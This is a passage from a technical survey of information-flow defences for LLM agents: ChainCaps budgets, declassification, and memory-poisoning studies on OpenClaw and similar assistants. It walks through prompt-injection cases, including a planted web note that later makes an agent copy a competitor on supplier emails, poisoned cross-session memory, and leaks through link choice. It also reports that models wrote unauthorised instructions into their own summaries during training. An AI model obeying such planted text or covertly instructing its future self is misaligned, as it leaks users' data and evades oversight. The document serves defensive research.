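B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

A value computed from other values may go only where all of them could go. Before a call that sends or changes something, ChainCaps works out which values contributed to the call's arguments. It allows the call only if the destination is in every contributing value's budget, the set of destinations that value may go to.

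Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prepares a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. Suppose the company allows salary data to appear only on the user's screen. Each call is permitted on its own, but the email would break that rule by sending salary data out of the company.

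| Value | Screen | Email | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No | No |
| Industry benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit for the summarising tool's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | No | No |

The summary inherits the spreadsheet's budget, so ChainCaps lets the agent show it to the user but blocks the email. The block applies whether a planted instruction, a careless user or the model's own mistake led to the attempt.

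A model can also copy from its context without any visible link to the source, so ChainCaps keeps a budget for the whole context and applies it to everything the model writes. The order of calls therefore matters here too. If the manifest for `fetch_url` declares that the tool can send data out, as it should, the agent has to fetch the benchmarks before it opens the spreadsheet, because afterwards the budget for any web address the model writes allows only the screen.

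### The non-amplification theorem

ChainCaps guarantees that combining tools never adds permissions. If it allows a call without a special release, then every source that contributed to the call's arguments had permission for that destination from the start:

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every contributing source o

Req(t, a) is the destination that tool t needs when the agent calls it with arguments a, and Init(o) is the starting budget of source o. The proof is that data starts with its source's budget, and every later step takes an intersection, which can remove destinations but never add one. Any destination that remains at the final check must therefore have been in every starting budget. Summarising, translating or reformatting the salary data cannot give it a permission it did not start with.

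In the office example, the company could allow its contract with each supplier to reach only the screen and that supplier's website. After reading one contract, the assistant could still open that supplier's price list, but a request to the competitor's server would fail. After reading contracts with two suppliers, it could contact neither, because the screen is the only destination both contracts allow. This would also stop a supplier from learning its rivals' discounts, which a fixed list of approved domains would not prevent.

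The theorem holds only if the manifests are correct, every relevant call passes through ChainCaps, and the movement of data is visible to ChainCaps. The theorem does not depend on the model's ability to resist prompt injection.

### Declassification: approving a release

Sometimes the restricted data should go out. The head of human resources might decide that a summary containing only averages may go to the distribution list after all. A deliberate, recorded decision of this kind is called declassification. ChainCaps implements it with signed tokens, each valid once, for one request and the sources behind it. An attacker can't forge a token or reuse one for another recipient. If the company lets only people issue tokens, a person has to approve each declassification.

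The person then decides whether certain data may go to certain recipients, which is a clearer question than whether `send_email` may run. In Microsoft's example policy for Teams messages, the software sends the message without asking if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise it asks for approval and lists the people who would gain access.

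Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lift all restrictions on private data at once, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. In Prudentia, people approve individual calls instead. ChainCaps' tokens are just as narrow, so the two designs are more similar than their terminology suggests.

Prudentia lets users declare untrusted data trustworthy, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can either endorse the email once or approve ten calls. Endorsement saves nine interruptions, but if the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, the agent can act on it without asking again.

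No one seems to have tested whether people judge releases better than they judge ordinary tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop every call that resulted from an attack, and left the design of the prompts to future work. Experience with approval prompts for single calls gives little reason to assume this, though a prompt that says where the data came from and who would newly be able to read it includes facts those prompts usually lack.

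### How much ChainCaps blocks

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 containing attacks and 26 harmless. They ran each task three times on each of five models, with and without ChainCaps. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or helped authorise an action there.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
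|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, the models completed every harmless task. With it, two of them completed 4% fewer, or about three of 78 runs each. The checks added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call, which no user would notice.

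All five models now have successors, so the rates without ChainCaps are out of date. The rates with ChainCaps are more likely to hold for newer models, because the proxy applies the same rule whichever model proposes the call. But Jiang and colleagues wrote the tasks and the best manifests themselves, and they concentrated on attacks that combine tools. The results show that the method can work under good conditions, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on an ordinary company's tasks.

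Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through simplified versions of other defences. On the Claude Sonnet 4 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attacks and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.7%. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because the simplified version gave each value a single sensitivity level. The real FIDES can also use lists of permitted readers and intersect them, much as ChainCaps does with destinations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ways of expressing a policy, not complete systems.

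### Restrictions accumulate

Intersections can only remove destinations, so over a long session the agent tends to lose permission to send anything anywhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens with one record for the whole session. Suppose a session has n calls, and m of them, at random positions, return restricted data. On average, the first restricted result arrives at call (n + 1)/(m + 1). The share of calls from that point on is

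m(n + 1) / ((m + 1)n)

In a session of 20 calls, one restricted result puts about 53% of the calls under restrictions on average. Four restricted results raise that to 84%, and ten raise it to 95%. The restrictions affect only calls that send data out or make changes, but those calls are often the purpose of the session.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated the same process in systems of several agents that exchange data. They compared each system with an ideal arrangement in which data travels only directly to the agent that needs it. The avoidable restrictions grew as tasks involved more calls. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but restrictions spread even in the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that even the best-designed system of this kind needs some form of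 declassification.

Resetting ChainCaps' budget for the context between tasks also helps. When Jiang and colleagues did this, wrongly blocked calls in difficult harmless scenarios fell from 45% to 20%. The reset is safe only if the software also empties the model's context. Otherwise the model could still read the salary figures after the restriction on them was gone. A 20% rate of false alarms is still high, and a company that sends each one to a person for declassification would recreate the tiring prompts it wanted to avoid.

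*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much a result reveals about each source. A summary that barely depends on the salary spreadsheet would carry only a weak restriction. This would reduce false alarms, but the estimates would have to be very accurate, since a valuable secret such as a discount can be only a few bits long.

### Somebody has to write the manifests

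The effectiveness of labels and budgets depends on the quality of the information entered about each tool. Jiang and colleagues measured this by running ChainCaps with manifests of different quality.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

Naive manifests let most attacks through and stopped half the legitimate work. A checklist recovered most of the difference, which is encouraging for companies without specialists. The percentages match ten and three out of eleven, so the test may have included only eleven attacks, and the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the gap between 100% and 27.3% is larger than any difference between models in the main experiment, and Jiang and colleagues consider manifest quality the main obstacle to using their system.

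Good manifests take work to write. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a policy for the tool. Until a server has a good manifest, MCP's existing hints could supply rough labels.

Protection also depends on how the system treats a tool that has no manifest. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. ChainCaps instead checks an unknown tool's name and description for suspicious words and blocks calls that might send data out. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, this method found every tool that could send data out, but it also raised many false alarms. For a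 company that connects tools from many makers, blocking first is the safer default, because an employee will report a tool that doesn't work but will probably not notice a leak.

### Flows that the labels miss

The attacks that still got past ChainCaps mostly involved scripts and shell commands. An agent can write data into a script and run the script later, or pass data from one program to another within a single command. ChainCaps monitors the call that starts the command but not what happens inside it. A company would need controls in the operating system or on the network to catch these cases.

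Information can also leak through the agent's choices. FIDES tracks data that moves from one call to another, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could still learn something from which calls the agent makes and in what order. Ayush Paul's attack on `web_fetch` had Claude spell out a name this way, through its choice of links. Guaranteeing that no such leak occurs would in practice mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

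*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios built around flows that are hard to track. In one, a web page causes an agent to include a patient's diagnosis in a memo, reworded so that it shares no phrase with the original. In another, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls next, so it sends its research results to the attacker. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, compares meanings and tests whether the agent would still have made a call without the suspicious text. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, while rules modelled on FIDES scored 0.52.

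Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark to contain the flows that NeuroTaint looks for, so the size of the gap is not surprising. NeuroTaint examines sessions after they finish, so it can help a company find out how data escaped but can't stop the call that sends it.

The two-entry record would handle the poisoned search result better than more precise tracking. If the context also contained private data, the redirected call would need approval because it sends something out, and the software would not have to work out why the model chose it. *AgentKernel* describes the same trade-off for memory. Labelling each item separately makes far more of an agent's memory usable, but unlike a session-wide label, it lets an attacker give a text too weak a label by obscuring where it came from.

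## Where does a session end, and can the combination form across sessions or agents?

A set-level rule counts the tools an agent holds in one session, and a session-level rule tracks what has entered one context. Both reset when a new session starts. That is safe only if nothing from the earlier session can influence the later one, but many agents save notes for use in later sessions.

### What a fresh context clears

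*Agents Rule of Two* allows an agent to avoid supervision by starting a new session with a fresh context. This removes the earlier conversation and its tool results, including any planted instructions, but not anything the agent saved elsewhere.

| What survives | How it gets into a later context |
|---|---|
| Saved memory | The software loads it at the start, or the agent searches it |
| Files | The agent opens them for another task |
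| Drafts | An agent that can send messages picks up text that an earlier one wrote |
| Scheduled tasks | The software starts the agent with saved instructions while the user is away |
| Summaries | The model summarises a long task when its context fills up, and the next context starts from the summary |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts each session by loading the user's standing instructions and the notes Claude wrote in earlier sessions.

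Summaries are easy to overlook because the user sees one continuous task. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some models had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries during training. One training run produced 27 summaries containing these instructions, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. The models wrote these instructions themselves, but a summary could also carry forward text written by a stranger.

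### A note from Monday, read on Tuesday

Suppose the company splits the office assistant's work between two agents. On Monday, an agent with `fetch_url` and a tool for saving notes researches suppliers. On one page it reads, the competitor has written that suppliers expect a copy of all price correspondence at a certain email address. The agent saves this as a useful fact. This agent has no private data, so the competitor can't steal anything yet.

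On Tuesday, an agent writes to a supplier about its discount. The agent can search the company's files, read the saved notes and send email. It finds the note, mistakes it for office procedure and copies the competitor on the email. This agent has not opened a web page or read a stranger's email.

| Session | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
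| Tuesday, if the note counts as the company's own text | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Tuesday, if the note keeps its untrusted label | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A stranger decided what the note contains, even though the company's own agent saved it. Software that judges a file by its author would therefore wrongly mark the note as trusted. If the note keeps its untrusted label, the two-entry record for Tuesday changes to "yes" for untrusted content when the agent reads it. Once the agent has also opened the contract, the email needs approval. Without the label, both sessions appear to satisfy Meta's rule and the discount still reaches the competitor.

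Private data can also carry over between sessions. In a scenario from Cai and colleagues' benchmark, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth to draft a report. If the agent that retrieves it had no other access to confidential files, a list of its tools would not show that it could read private data. So a saved note needs labels for both untrusted content and private data. NeuroTaint saves its tracking records along with the agent's memory and restores them in a later session.

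### OpenClaw and poisoned memory

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files and run commands. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. By March 2026 it had more stars on GitHub than any other software project. OpenClaw has all three capabilities in one program. Its marketplace for skills is called ClawHub.

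According to OpenClaw's documentation, the assistant remembers only what it saves to disk, in plain text files. It loads its long-term memory file at the start of a session. The `/new` and `/reset` commands, which start afresh, also load the notes from today and yesterday, so a user who resets OpenClaw on Tuesday puts Monday's note back into the context.

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, tested how much such files influence an agent. They added a harmless writing convention to OpenClaw's memory, which was to end each document with a short review of risks and assumptions. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it, but never when the user's instructions overrode it. A planted note can therefore work without looking like an attack, because the agent treats its memory as guidance.

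Ma and colleagues placed hostile text in emails, chat posts, a forum and a marketplace, where OpenClaw would find it during an ordinary task. They then started a new session that kept the resulting memory files but not the conversation history. The attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%) across four models. Half of the scenarios aimed only to direct the agent to a false source. In the two that aimed to send the user's messages to an attacker, the attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49 of 60 trials.

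Other studies from 2026 found similar rates:

- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, sent one email per test. They counted a success only if the agent saved a false memory, its reply didn't reveal this, and the memory affected a later session. This happened in 87.5% of tests on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Claude Code's developer kit with Sonnet 4.6.
- Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, got a malicious rule into the memory of Claude Code or OpenClaw in 61.7% to 77.5% of attempts, depending on the setup. The rule then worked in later sessions in 30.8% to 92.5% of cases.
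- Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, planted instructions in a simulated email assistant that took effect only when the user discussed a subject such as tax or health. After 100 harmless sessions, 80% to 85% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro still sent the user's details to the attacker when the assistant kept its memory in a separate store.

These rates are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues kept only test cases in which the false memory had already misled OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted by hand, so their 87.5% mainly measures how often the email could plant that memory. In Huang and colleagues' study, the highest cross-session rate exceeds the highest rate of successful writes, so it presumably covers only attempts in which the write succeeded. Newer versions of the models may resist these attacks better.

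The risk across sessions also depends on how the software loads memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned memory affected later sessions in OpenClaw and in Hermes, another personal agent, but considerably more often in Hermes. Hermes loads its saved memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw in their tests retrieved it only when the agent called a search tool.

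OpenClaw did much better in one public test. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a contest in which anyone could email an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret file. More than 6,000 emails failed. But the assistant had instructions not to reply to emails or change its own files because of them, and contestants were trying to make it leak the file immediately. The contest did not test whether a planted note could mislead the assistant later, when its owner asked for something that required sending private data.

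### Dividing tools between a reader and an actor

Developers can also split a task between agents that work at the same time. A main agent starts a sub-agent, which has its own context and does part of the work. By Meta's definition, each sub-agent's work is a separate session, so the same problem arises even with no gap between sessions.

OpenClaw's security documentation recommends that a reader agent with few or no tools summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. The reader can't leak anything if it has no private data and no outward channel. But the main agent has both, and a free-text summary can carry a stranger's instructions to it.

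In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured the effect of such a division. They collected 649 planted emails that had made a single GPT-5-mini agent send an unauthorised message, and tried them on three other designs.

| Design | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| A reader and an actor that can send email | 2 (0.31%) |
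| A reader and an actor, with a structured summary between them | 0 |

Dividing the work between agents provided most of the protection, but the attackers had written these emails to fool a single agent. The structured summary had fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items, some of which held free text. Injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the design that stopped every attack. The actor didn't follow it, but an attacker who knew the design could word the email so that the injected content survived summarising, which Cheng and Tsao did not test.

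A fixed set of values is much safer. In the price comparison, the reader could be limited to answering "higher", "lower" or "same", which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A 500-character summary, at 4.75 bits per character, can carry about 2,400 bits, which is enough for an address and instructions on what to send there. A planted email could still make the reader give the wrong answer, but it couldn't give the actor a new recipient.

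The restriction also limits what the agents can do together. A reading agent that can return only one of three answers can't pass on what Anna asked for in her last email. If it has to pass on an email address, the software must check the address against a list that strangers can't edit, because otherwise an attacker can choose the destination.

Ma and colleagues' defence, also called ZoneClaw, checks claims from outside content before they enter trusted memory. An Observer reads the content and stores its claims in low-trust memory, but can't act on them. A Planner and an Executor carry out the user's task using only trusted memory. A Gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if the user's policies or existing trusted memory support it. With this design, 6 of 480 attacks succeeded instead of 372, and the agent completed its ordinary task in 458 trials.

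When Ma and colleagues kept the separate roles but copied everything the Observer stored into trusted memory, attacks that leaked messages succeeded in 15 of 30 trials. They succeeded in 25 trials without any defence and in none with the full design. Separating the roles therefore gave limited protection when text could pass between them unchecked. The Gatekeeper is a language model, so it could make mistakes. Two attacks designed to get past it failed in all 30 trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

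### Counting a group as one agent

Spera gives a criterion for groups of agents that are each safe alone. If A₁ to Aₙ are their sets of capabilities, the group is unsafe exactly when some minimal unsafe set B fits inside their union:

B ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

Say Monday's agent has access to untrusted content and an outward channel, and Tuesday's has access to private data and an outward channel. Together they have all three capabilities, so the pair is unsafe. By the same reasoning, a reader agent and an actor agent that exchange free text are also unsafe together.

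The criterion treats each agent as if it could use every other agent's capabilities. This is too strict for two agents that never exchange anything, and for a reading agent that can pass on only one of three words. A company should therefore apply it only to agents and sessions that can leave free text or private data for one another. For an OpenClaw assistant with unlabelled memory files, that means counting every tool the assistant has held since those files were created.

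### What has to persist

Labels let a company avoid counting months of work as one session. Das and colleagues prove that the following rules stop an attack like the one on Monday and Tuesday:

1. A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads outside content or retrieves an untrusted note.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Everything the agent saves during an untrusted session permanently carries the untrusted label.
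4. The software blocks every outward call in an untrusted session.

The note was saved after Monday's agent opened the competitor's page, so the third rule labeled it untrusted. Tuesday's agent read the note before it could send the email, and the first rule then made Tuesday's session untrusted. The fourth rule allows the email only from a trusted session, so the email can't have gone out.

Das and colleagues compared these rules with simpler ones that restrict what the assistant may save. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable archive of past conversations.

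| Rule | Successful attacks | Average success on ordinary tasks | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | It forgets what it learned from email |
| Label notes and block sending | 0% | 71% | It can't reply to email it has read without a person's help |

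The fourth rule is stricter than the two-entry record because it applies even if the context contains no private data. If a company saved both labels with each note, it could use the milder rule across sessions, though an assistant that reads email would gain little.

Permanent labels also cause a problem for agents that load all their memory at the start of a session. A single untrusted note in OpenClaw's long-term memory file would make every later session untrusted from its first call. Any session with private data and an outward channel would then need approval, as it would under a set-level rule. To keep the advantage of tracking sessions, the software has to store untrusted notes separately and load them only when a task needs them. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a design that, like FIDES, gives the planning model only a reference to such a note.

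The labels must also persist through edits, and only declassification should remove them. OpenClaw's documentation describes a quarantine for memory files and a record of the session that last changed a file. Because the record keeps only the latest change, the session listed can be later than the one that caused the quarantine. A label that worked this way would be lost as soon as a trusted session edited the file, even to correct a typo.

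Das and colleagues' proof doesn't cover text that reaches memory without its label, for example when a script writes it to a file the software doesn't track. Software should therefore treat any unlabelled note as both untrusted and private, and do the same for unlabelled files, drafts, scheduled tasks, summaries and messages from other agents.
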